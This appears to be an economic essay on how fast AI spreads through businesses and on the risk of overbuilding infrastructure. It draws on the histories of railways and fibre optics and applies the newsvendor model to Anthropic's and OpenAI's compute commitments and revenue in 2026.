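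Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out the arrangements, developed over a long time, that help make people easy to hire. Schools certify what workers know, former employers vouch for them, and courts have settled who pays when they make a mistake. Most of this doesn't exist for AI workers. Like the shafts in a steam factory, the existing arrangements suit the old way of working and cost money to replace.

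Patel is right about much of 2025, however. The clips he rejected were below his standard, so the task had not reached its capability date, or at least had not reached break-even once he counted his time for corrections. In the GDPval office tasks, the best of OpenAI's models saved only about 15 percent after review, which a busy manager could reasonably ignore. Low use that year is therefore weak evidence for slow diffusion.

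Anthropic is a useful comparison because its staff face few of the obstacles that Amodei described. He estimated in the interview that coding models were speeding up the company's work by 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. These gains were modest even with almost no diffusion problem, so the models themselves were probably the limit. The November estimate by Lifland and colleagues, based on METR's assessment, is that AI speeds up work at Anthropic by about 70 percent, though with a wide range. Few ordinary firms report gains close to that, even though they can buy many of the same models. Some of their work suits AI less well, but the gap suggests that diffusion matters more now than it did when Patel and Amodei spoke.

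### Why software came first and medicine is slower

In May 2026, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector, which includes software, used AI, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The share was 33.9 percent in finance and insurance and about 14 percent in retail.

Programming had advantages for AI that most other jobs lack. Patel pointed out that a codebase is a written memory, so a model can read in minutes what takes a new employee months to learn. In a hospital or a sales office, much of the equivalent knowledge is in people's heads. Programmers can also run automatic tests to reduce review time, and they can undo most mistakes before a customer sees them. And programmers already liked trying new software.

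In the survey period that ended on November 1, 2026, 25.3 percent of health and social care businesses used AI, almost the same as the national figure. Nursing and residential homes used it about half as much as doctors' offices and other outpatient care. But this simple measure counts a clinic that drafts letters with AI the same as one that diagnoses patients with it. Across all sectors, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that people mainly used generative AI for writing, analyzing documents and searching for information.

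Diagnosis and treatment face further delays. A developer may need a clinical trial, then approval from a regulator, then agreement from insurers to pay, and a hospital will want to know who is liable for a missed tumor. If all this takes three years and AI progresses at the pace METR measures on software tasks, the length of task that models can handle will double ten times, and the hospital would be buying a badly outdated system. The US Food and Drug Administration has tried to reduce this problem by approving certain planned updates in advance. That helps with small improvements, but a completely new model may need new evidence.

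Amodei expects medicine to be among the slower fields. He noted that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, even in an emergency. Patel replied that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and that better science could change this. Both points are sound, but they apply to different parts of the delay. More capable AI could choose better drugs to test, but doctors would still have to wait five years to see whether patients survived that long.

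Legal work is a less certain case. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matched about 790,000 work-related chatbot conversations to a government list of occupational tasks. Among white-collar fields, legal services used AI least. The data include models as old as GPT-3.5, which lawyers had good reason to distrust, so law may have caught up since. The researchers also tested an AI agent on nine occupations and concluded it could do more than people were using AI for. But the model they tested had also written the tests, and an AI graded the results. Even so, the agent got only about 60 percent of the required software commands right, so an employer could not have left it unsupervised.

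### If AI can do its own integration

Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around itself, an AI system might be able to reorganize a firm around itself by connecting to the firm's records, rewriting old software and training the staff. Amodei gave the example of an outdated program that checks code before release, which he said Claude can rewrite, but only if somebody tells it to.

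How much this would help depends on how much of the delay is technical work. If a project takes *T* months, of which *h* depend on human decisions, and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the new delay is

*h + (T − h)/s*

Suppose a bank needs 24 months to adopt a system, 12 for technical work and 12 for legal review, negotiation with staff and approval by its board. If AI does the technical work ten times faster, the bank needs 13.2 months. Even if that work took no time, the bank would need 12. To get below 12 months, it would have to let AI do some of the reviewing too, or drop some of the approvals. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's customers already take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process.

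New firms could avoid most of the delay by designing their work around AI from the start, as growing industries did when they built factories designed for electricity. Patel suggested that if established companies don't want to use brilliant AI workers, those workers will start their own companies. How fast this would change an industry depends on how quickly customers switch to the new firms. If new firms take 5 percent of the remaining business each year, they need 13 to 14 years to win half the market. At 20 percent, they need about three. Customers switch photo apps more readily than banks, and some new firms are harder to start, such as hospitals, which need a license and a building.

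The lag should be much shorter for office work than it was for electric motors, since most firms don't need a new building to use AI. There is little sign so far that self-integration shortens it further. If AI were doing the hard part of the installation, small firms with no engineers should be catching up with large ones, but the St. Louis Fed reports that AI is spreading fastest among large and medium-sized businesses.

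Surveys could test the claim more directly by asking how many months passed between a firm's first trial of an AI system and its routine use. That time should shrink with each generation of models, most of all at firms with old software. To separate diffusion from capability, AI companies could publish how customers' use of a single model changes in the months after its release. If customers keep giving an unchanged model more kinds of work, they are still learning to use it. If their use jumps only when a better model comes out, Patel is right that the old one wasn't good enough.

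The share of all work done with AI will matter most. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from 5 percent of factory power to half. To spread four times as fast, AI would have to go from 5.7 percent of work at the end of 2025 to half by the end of 2030. On that path, its share would reach about 16 percent by the end of 2027 if it followed the S-shaped curve usual for new technologies.

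## What happened when infrastructure was built before demand

When customers are slow to adopt a new product, a software company can stop hiring and wait. Companies that build railways or cable networks can adjust much less. Half-built infrastructure, such as an unfinished bridge, earns nothing, so they must spend most of the money before they can learn from early sales that the forecast was wrong.

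Debt can turn a disappointing result into a bankruptcy. Suppose a railway costs $100 million and its builders expect an operating profit of $10 million a year, but it makes only $5 million. If shareholders paid for the whole line, they earn 5 percent instead of the expected 10. If the company borrowed $80 million at 7 percent, it owes $5.6 million a year in interest and can't pay it out of profit, even if traffic is growing.

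Competition can also produce too much capacity even when the forecast is right. If five companies each build enough to serve 40 percent of the market, together they build twice what the market needs. Prices stay high until the new capacity opens, so the companies have little warning. The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, adds that companies may know they are overinvesting as a group and still go ahead, because each thinks the winner's reward will be enormous.

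### Britain's railway mania

The success of the railways built in the 1830s encouraged British investors in the 1840s. They had backed those railways when nobody knew whether the technology would pay, and the network grew from 208 miles in 1833 to 2,044 in 1843. Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) found that these lines typically cost about twice the estimate, but that their revenue was close to forecast. After some painful years, investors were earning 5 or 6 percent, and 10 percent on a few lines, when government bonds paid about 3 percent.

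Many investors came to expect 10 percent from new lines too. Between 1844 and 1847 Parliament authorized about 9,400 more miles of railway. Railway share prices peaked in July 1845, before most of the construction had begun, and railway spending peaked two years later at 7.3 percent of GDP. Many shareholders had paid only part of the price of their shares and owed the rest in installments. By the time they had serious doubts, companies had spent so much that finishing a line for a small return looked better than abandoning it.

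Traffic grew quickly, but the network grew faster:

| Year | Investment during the year | Miles open | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | £4.8 million | 2,044 | £4.5 million | £2,202 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2,441 | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 3,945 | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5,345 | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1851 | £9.9 million | 6,890 | £14.4 million | £2,090 |

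Revenue per mile did not regain its 1845 level until 1856.

Railway companies hired specialists called traffic takers to estimate demand. Their basic method was to count the stagecoach passengers along a route and assume that twice as many people would go by train. That worked well when one railway replaced one road, but it failed when several companies claimed the same passengers. The promoters of a line to Harrogate expected £20,000 a year, but it took in £10,557 because by then three lines served the town.

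Anyone could have checked the total, as Odlyzko shows. Stagecoach passengers traveled about 358 million miles in 1834. Doubling that, at the usual fare of two old pence a mile (a 120th of a pound), gives

*358 million × 2 ÷ 120 ≈ £6 million a year*

Freight would have added about £3 million at the 1845 ratio, for a total of £9 million. But the traffic takers' forecasts for all the authorized lines added up to at least £24 million a year by about 1851. Investors who wanted a 10 percent return on the £200 million to £400 million they expected to spend needed between £30 million and £60 million a year.

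Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, so the £9 million ceiling was more than a third too low, mainly because freight grew far more than the method allowed for. The ceiling would still have led an investor to the right decision, since the railways earned less than half of even the lower figure investors needed.

Investors had trouble seeing this partly because the industry publicized passenger numbers instead. On 13 established lines, passenger numbers in 1846 were 230 percent of the original estimates. But passengers took shorter trips and paid lower fares than expected, so revenue on the older lines was only about on target.

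The boom's opponents didn't help investors much either. *The Times* and the *Economist* warned that railway construction would drain money from the rest of the economy. James Morrison, a very rich merchant and member of Parliament, feared that railways would make too much profit, which gave investors little reason to sell their shares. The science writer Dionysius Lardner published figures in October 1846 implying that the industry as a whole would earn very little, but investors ignored him.

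Three errors combined to cause the losses. Construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, running the railways took about half of revenue instead of 40 percent, and revenue was 30 to 40 percent below forecast. Official projections were for a profit of about 7 percent, or £7 on revenue of about £11.67 for every £100 of planned investment. If revenue was 35 percent lower and half of it went on expenses, the profit was about £3.80 on £150 of actual spending, or 2.5 percent, which was less than government bonds paid.

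Railway shares fell 64 percent between July 1845 and October 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway, whose share price rose from £50 to £120 and then fell to £20 by the end of 1849. Holders of bonds or preference shares, whom companies had to pay before ordinary shareholders, mostly did very well.

Some economists reject Odlyzko's view that investors suffered from a collective hallucination, because share prices followed dividends, growth and risk throughout the period. That may be true, but it wouldn't make the forecasts accurate. Investors could have priced shares reasonably given the dividends of 1845 and still ignored how thousands of miles of new track would affect later dividends.

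Central planning by the government might not have avoided the waste. Odlyzko (2016) argues that in the 1840s it would probably have produced an even less efficient network, because very few people at the time had correct ideas about economic growth.

The enthusiasts had expected Britain to have 20,000 to 30,000 miles of railway by about 1850. The network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, so their estimate of its size was quite good but some 70 years early.

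### The American railroad failures of 1873

American railroads relied much more on debt. According to Ahamed, the network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and bonds paid for more than three-quarters of railroad construction. Companies duplicated each other's lines and built through thinly populated country. By the fall of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends.

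The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By early 1873 he had raised only $14 million. He began putting his bank's money into the railroad, even though depositors could demand that money back at any time. On September 18 the large New York banks refused to lend him any more, and his bank closed.

The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. In Britain, ordinary shareholders had absorbed most of the railway losses, but in the United States the losses spread to lenders, and the panic made it hard for other railroads to raise money. Ahamed estimates that it set the network back by half a decade.

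### Fibre and the traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, American companies spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks. Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. An April 1998 paper from the US Department of Commerce attributed this estimate to UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers (Odlyzko, quoted in a mailing list post by Mauch, 2010).

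In *off-topic* (2010), a later message to the list, Odlyzko explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about capacity, not traffic, and only about their own network. As with the railway passengers, people had applied a growth figure for one quantity to another.

If traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 12.5-fold a year. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, it actually grew about 100 percent a year. The faster rate had some basis, because American internet traffic grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996. Growth then slowed, but people kept quoting the old rate for years.

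They also applied it to all long-distance traffic, even though most long-distance capacity in 1997 carried telephone calls and companies' private data, which grew far more slowly than the internet. The table uses estimates from Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) and assumes that each growth rate lasted four years.

| Use of long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001, with the 1997 total as 1 |
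|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 1.7 |
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.0 |

Total demand grew about fourfold over those four years. The total length of long-distance fiber grew about fivefold, which would have roughly matched demand if nothing else had changed. But new equipment could send many colors of light down one strand at once, which raised each strand's capacity about a hundredfold, so total potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

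Someone who believed the 100-day claim would not have seen a glut coming. At that rate, internet traffic would have grown about 25,000-fold in four years and total demand about 2,500-fold, so even 500 times the old capacity would have looked far too small.

Most of the new fibre carried no traffic at first. Estimates from the years after the crash commonly put the unlit share of long-distance fibre at 85 to 95 percent or more. Those figures somewhat exaggerate the builders' mistake, because digging the trench is the expensive part and it makes sense to put spare strands in it. The fall in wholesale prices, which reached around 90 percent within a few years on some busy routes, is better evidence of a glut.

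The spare fibre came into use gradually. Soon after the crash, Coffman and Odlyzko wrote in *Growth of the Internet* that supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling annually. At the growth rates in the table, filling every strand to its full potential would have taken about eight more years, until around 2010. Google and other companies were acquiring unused fibre by the mid-2000s, and streaming video later filled much more of it.

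By then many of the original owners had lost their money. Global Crossing, founded in 1997, built a network that reached 27 countries. In 2001 it raised another $1 billion and said the network was "fully funded". *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past* (Sharp, 2026) recounts that the company filed for bankruptcy 221 days later. Much of the network is still in use, but the shareholders got nothing. The founder had sold about $700 million of stock before the collapse.

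Thoelcke (2026), in *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom*, notes that lenders did better in the telecom bust because they had the first claim on what was left. But a first claim on a bankrupt network doesn't guarantee full repayment. Global Crossing had owed about $12 billion, and a Singaporean company bought a majority stake in it for $250 million. Like the investors who bought Iridium's satellites, the new owners could make money at prices that would never have repaid the builders.

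### How often building booms end in a bust

Railways and fibre are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often building booms fail. William Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required physical construction. Three in four ended in a bust, including British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s (Warren and Gildea, 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*). Share prices in these busts fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak.

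With 200 booms, the margin of sampling error on the three-in-four figure is only about six percentage points either way. The definitions of boom and bust matter much more, and Warren and Gildea's summary gives neither. If a bust means a large fall in share prices, the 58 percent figure partly follows from the definition. A boom that faded gently might never have entered the list, which would make busts look more common. Railway booms in neighboring countries also aren't independent cases if the same investors paid for several of them.

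An earlier essay from the same publication, Exponential View (2025), used a 50 percent fall in investment from its peak as one sign of a bubble. Gildea may have used a different test, but British railways show that this one can flag a boom that pays off. Railway investment fell 70 percent between 1847 and 1850, so the mania of the 1840s easily meets the threshold. But investment had also fallen 56 percent between 1839 and 1843, after the boom of the 1830s, which eventually paid its investors reasonably well. The test correctly detects that construction stopped, but not whether the lines were a bad investment.

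A fall from the peak is also a poor measure of the average investor's loss. If shares drop 58 percent, someone who bought at half the peak price is down 16 percent before dividends, while someone who bought at the peak needs the price to rise almost 140 percent to break even.

*The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites another study with nearly the same rate, in which 37 of 51 innovations from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries (73 percent) led to bubbles. The agreement adds a little confidence, but the two lists probably share many technologies. A bust seems more likely than not once a large building boom is under way, but the studies are much less useful for predicting when it will come.

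### Perez's theory of installation and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez has proposed a reason for these busts and for the wide use that often follows them. Alhambra Partners' *Weekly Market Pulse The Turning Point* describes the sequence as installation, a turning point, and deployment. During installation, investors hoping for quick gains pay for far more infrastructure than current customers need. A crash then ends the speculation. During deployment, companies put the infrastructure to ordinary use, often after its price has fallen, and governments and businesses adapt their rules and habits to it.

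Perez's account explains how a crash can help adoption. A new owner who bought a network for a fraction of what it cost to build can charge less, which makes more uses worth paying for. The account also fits the evidence that businesses need years to reorganize around a new technology. Fibre followed Perez's sequence fairly well, with speculation before 2001 and wide use afterwards.

The obvious objection is that there are very few cases. Mindstone's *AI as The New Industrial Revolution*, a talk that uses similar stages, counts five technological revolutions since 1770. Even if all five had followed the sequence, it could plausibly hold as little as 55 percent of the time, since at that rate it would still hold five times in a row about once in 20 tries. That calculation is generous to the theory because it assumes that someone wrote the theory down before looking at the cases.

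The stages in Perez's theory are also flexible. British railways had a boom and a slump in the 1830s before the much larger ones of the 1840s, so an observer in 1843 could easily have thought the turning point had passed. Perez treats the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as parts of one turning point, which may be a sensible reading but makes the theory harder to prove wrong.

Burnett's *Understanding Technological Revolutions* claims only that the structure repeats. The stages can vary in length, and the outcomes aren't fixed in advance. This limited claim makes her theory more believable but less useful to an investor. The revolutions in the Mindstone talk mostly lasted 45 to 60 years, and the shortest lasted about 33. An investor who knows only that deployment will follow installation can't tell whether to expect customers in three years or fifteen.

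### When a useful network never repays its builders

*Technology Bubbles* (Krugman, 2025) points out that the enthusiasts of Britain's railway mania were right that trains would transform society. That did not make the railways profitable. *AI speculative boom* (Johnson and Novelli, 2025) distinguishes booms that build something useful from those that don't. That distinction matters for society, but investors also need to know whether they will get their money back.

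| Building boom | Did the technology succeed? | Did people eventually use the network? | Did the original investors get their money back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | Yes | Yes | Yes, with returns of 5–6% a year after a difficult wait |
| British railways, 1840s | Yes | Mostly | Lenders usually did, but many shareholders lost heavily |
| American railroads, early 1870s | Yes | Mostly, though some lines duplicated others | Many did not, and a third of bonds stopped paying interest |
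| American fibre, late 1990s | Yes | Much of it, over about a decade | Many did not |

A boom can also leave behind a working network that something better soon replaces. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) gives the example of canals built in the first half of the nineteenth century, which railways made redundant. A canal owner who waited for traffic to grow would have lost it to the railways.

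Waiting is expensive even without a rival. If investors need 8 percent a year, a $100 million network that earns nothing for eight years must then be worth $185 million to repay them. Unlit fibre could at least survive the wait, because buried glass lasts for decades and newer equipment at each end made it more useful. Much of a railway's cost was in land, bridges and embankments, which also last. An AI chip could be obsolete in well under eight years.

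## Buying computing capacity before the demand is known

In their February 2026 interview, Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if he expected his "country of geniuses" so soon. Amodei replied that a company can be right about AI, misjudge the timing of its revenue by one year and go bankrupt. Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so he had to decide at the start of 2026 how much compute Anthropic would have at the end of 2027.

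### Amodei's argument in numbers

Anthropic's annualized revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was then about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion, while fivefold growth would bring it to $250 billion. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue at the end of 2027 would be only $100 billion.

If Anthropic had trusted the tenfold forecast and ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, fivefold growth would have left it $750 billion short in the first year, and a one-year delay $900 billion short. Amodei assumed a five-year contract, which makes the total commitment $5 trillion. He said that the company would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion, and that "no hedge on earth" could prevent it.

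His example is somewhat extreme, because a company that spends $1 trillion on compute to earn $1 trillion makes no profit even if its forecast is perfect. The table shows first-year profit in billions of dollars, before wages and other costs, assuming that each dollar of compute can serve up to two dollars of revenue.

| Compute bought | Tenfold growth | Fivefold growth | One-year delay | Average if equally likely |
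|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | −750 | −900 | −550 |
| $500 | +500 | −250 | −400 | −50 |
| $125 | +125 | +125 | −25 | +75 |
| $50 | +50 | +50 | +50 | +50 |

Buying $500 billion of compute earns the most if growth continues, but it loses money on average. In the delay case, the only error is timing. The company loses $400 billion in the first year and makes $500 billion in the second, so it would recover if it could borrow $400 billion for a year, but few lenders would lend that much to a company whose forecast had just failed.

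### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers in the morning and can't return the unsold ones. Let each unit of compute cost *c* and earn *r* if a customer uses it, and let *F(q)* be the probability that demand is no more than *q* units. One more unit costs *c* for certain and earns *r* only if demand exceeds *q*, so it is worth buying as long as *r(1 − F(q))* is greater than *c*. The buyer should therefore stop where

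*F(q) = (r − c)/r*

If revenue is twice the cost, the right side is 1/2 and the company should buy enough for its median forecast. If revenue is three times the cost, the right side is 2/3. The $125 billion purchase had the best average result in the table because it exactly meets demand in the middle case.

The rule is based only on average profit and ignores the risk of loss, which is a serious omission here. With revenue at three times cost and the same three equally likely cases, serving fivefold growth takes $83 billion of compute and serving tenfold growth takes $333 billion. Both purchases earn $117 billion on average, but the smaller one makes money in every case, while the larger one loses $83 billion in one case and $233 billion in another. A company that couldn't survive those losses should buy less.

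Multi-year contracts are another reason to buy less. A newspaper seller who orders too many papers can order fewer the next morning, but a company with a five-year contract pays for idle compute until demand catches up. It may also keep paying the old price while a competitor that waited buys better chips for less.

In December 2025, Amodei said he wanted to be confident of paying for Anthropic's compute even in the "10th percentile" scenario, in which revenue is worse than in 90 percent of the futures he considers (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*). This rule is less strict than buying only what customers would use in that scenario, because a company that would earn twice its compute costs at full use can leave half the compute idle and still pay for all of it. Amodei said his margins basically determine how much buffer he has (Sources, *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO'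 warning*).

Competition is a reason to buy more capacity, because a customer who meets a usage limit may leave and not come back. Suppose revenue is twice the cost of capacity, and each unit of unmet demand also loses future profit equal to the cost of one unit. Running short then costs twice as much per unit as having too much, so the buyer should have enough capacity to meet demand with a probability of two-thirds instead of one-half. An AI company can also train models on idle compute, so the excess isn't wasted.

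Patel argued that extra compute is worth more when a competitor is buying $1 trillion of it. Amodei agreed there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also thinks research has diminishing returns because results improve roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute yields about the same improvement but costs twice as much as the one before.

### Demand that surprised Anthropic

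In late 2025 Amodei did not know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May.

Anthropic had not bought enough compute to meet demand. In April its paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes. When Anthropic restricted use at busy times, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits. The analyst Dylan Patel warned that OpenAI was securing the best compute and that Anthropic might have to accept worse. But investors seemed to like Anthropic's caution, and demand for OpenAI's shares was falling.

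By October 31 Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026), compared with Todd's figure of about $65 billion for September. Revenue had grown about ninefold in ten months, faster than the tenfold annual growth that Amodei had thought too dangerous to bet on. At that rate, revenue would have risen less than sevenfold over the same period.

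That doesn't mean Amodei should have ordered $1 trillion a year of computing capacity. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third. The third-quarter rate equals about 4.6-fold growth a year, slightly below the fivefold growth that he said would ruin an overcommitted company. If it continued, annualized revenue would be about $480 billion at the end of 2027. A company that owed $1 trillion would still be in deep trouble, but a moderately larger purchase would have paid off.

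### What running short cost

Amodei told Patel that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. In his simplified example, a company buys $100 billion of compute. It uses half for research and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than the company expected, serving customers takes compute away from research and profit rises. If demand is lower, research gets more compute and the company loses money.

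Anthropic's second quarter fits this account, since compute was scarce and the company made an operating profit of $974 million. The third quarter fits less well, because Anthropic rented the compute it lacked. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term deals, about half of its compute bill, and had an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic says in the filing for its stock market listing that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

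The loss overstates the damage because it includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic didn't disclose how much extra it paid for short-term compute. If the premium was 50 percent, buying in advance would have saved about $1.7 billion in the quarter, or a tenth of its revenue.

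A company that can rent compute at short notice should also commit to less of it in advance, because running short costs it only the premium, not the whole sale. If short-term compute costs *s*, the newsvendor rule becomes *F(q) = (s − c)/s*. With a 50 percent premium, the right side is 1/3, so the company should commit only to the amount that demand has a two-thirds chance of exceeding and rent the rest as needed. The premium may have been worth paying to avoid guessing demand. But this works only if compute is available to rent, and the outages in April suggest that Anthropic couldn't always find enough.

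### Why the published totals differ

The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic rushed to sign contracts after demand took it by surprise. Journalists published different totals for these contracts. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) used the draft of the IPO filing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) used the first public version, which left the total blank, so reporters had to add up the contracts they could find. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) covers the amendment of November 10.

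| Total | When published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | November 2025 | Planned spending on American infrastructure |
| $518 billion | September 29, 2026 | Infrastructure deals with six partners |
| At least $475 billion | October 26 | Cloud computing purchases |
| Up to $750 billion | October 26 | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | All purchase commitments and leases |
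| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same, updated |

Even the highest total, the official figure, excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

The due dates matter more than the total for judging the risk. Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic has to pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year, which is more than the company's annualized revenue of $81 billion but far less than the $1 trillion a year in Amodei's example.

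The Financial Times calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of about $602 billion a year to justify its commitments. Its calculation treats them as roughly $1 trillion of invested capital, on which investors want 20 percent a year after tax, or $200 billion. At a 17 percent tax rate and a 40 percent operating margin,

*$200 billion ÷ 0.83 ÷ 0.40 ≈ $602 billion*

This threshold is probably too high. Most of the commitments are for compute that Anthropic will pay for over many years as it uses the capacity. The operating margin already accounts for such costs, so treating the payments as capital too counts them twice. If compute keeps taking 58 percent of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, payments of $117 billion would require revenue of about $200 billion a year, two and a half times the October level.

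### How much of Anthropic's revenue goes on compute

Published figures for compute as a share of revenue also vary. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that compute took 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 percent in the second. The research firm Sacra gives the same results as ratios of revenue to compute expense, 1.72 in the third quarter and 2.08 in the second. For the first nine months, compute took 57 percent of revenue. Together, these figures imply a share of about 72 percent in the first quarter, so the share rose between the second and third quarters but remained below its level at the start of the year.

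All of those figures include training and research. Kahn reports that serving customers cost only $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, or 15 percent of revenue. His figure of $9.7 billion for research compute probably includes other research costs, because it exceeds the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on all compute in those six months.

Under the newsvendor rule, Anthropic should buy enough compute for the 42nd percentile of demand if compute costs 58 percent of revenue, and enough for the 85th if it costs 15 percent. The 15 percent figure applies to a unit that would serve a customer Anthropic would otherwise turn away. The 58 percent figure counts the research that made the model worth buying as a cost of each sale, and a company that expects to keep training new models can't ignore that cost for long.

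### Customers who can leave

Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity even if it doesn't use it, but many of its customers can cut their use or leave at short notice. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn reports that as of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, less than a sixth of the compute payments due in the year starting in October.

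So far customers have mostly used their freedom to buy more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But customers who can increase their spending ninefold in a year could also cut it quickly. Prices are also falling, and Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

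To reduce the risk, Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November. Together those sums would cover its compute commitments for more than two years with no revenue, though not wages and other expenses. A one-year delay would still hurt its shareholders, but it is much less likely to bankrupt the company than it would have been in February.

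### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion in February and reached about $50 billion by early autumn. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in December 2026 in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

Two flat months don't establish a trend, but OpenAI has less room for a delay than Anthropic does. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Spread evenly, that is $175 billion a year, or 3.5 times its present revenue. Anthropic's average payments through 2030 are about 1.3 times its revenue. Some of OpenAI's deals weren't binding contracts, so it may be able to shrink or postpone them.

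OpenAI already spends much more than it earns. The Next Web reported in November, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter. It therefore needs continued investment to pay its bills. Amodei said in February that some of his competitors seemed not to understand the risks they were taking, though he declined to name them.

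In the same autumn, two companies selling similar products had very different results. Someone who had correctly forecast total demand for AI could still have bought far too much compute for one and too little for the other.

### Who loses money if the revenue doesn't arrive

AI companies rarely buy their chips and buildings outright. In one deal that Epoch AI traced, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will use. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys more than a gigawatt of computing systems built on Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. The chip designer Broadcom, which profits from the sale, has promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying.

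The lenders fall into three groups. The first lends $6 billion at one percentage point above the yield on American government bonds. The second lends $24 billion at 5.75 percent. The third lends $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent, is repaid last and has no guarantee from Broadcom. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the equipment sold. The table shows how much each party would lose after a sale if the full $34.5 billion were still outstanding.

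| Equipment sells for | First two groups lose | Broadcom pays | Third group loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the debt | Nothing | Nothing | $3.5 billion |
| 50% of the debt | Nothing | $12.8 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $1 billion | $29 billion, its reported limit | $4.5 billion |

The full amount will probably never be outstanding at once. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic's payments reduce the debt.

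Five more deals, worth about $15.2 billion, pay for the buildings. The data center company Fluidstack rents them for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Fluidstack's lease at one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, lasts ten years, but Anthropic's chip lease lasts five, so somebody will have to fill the building with new chips or renew the lease on the old ones halfway through.

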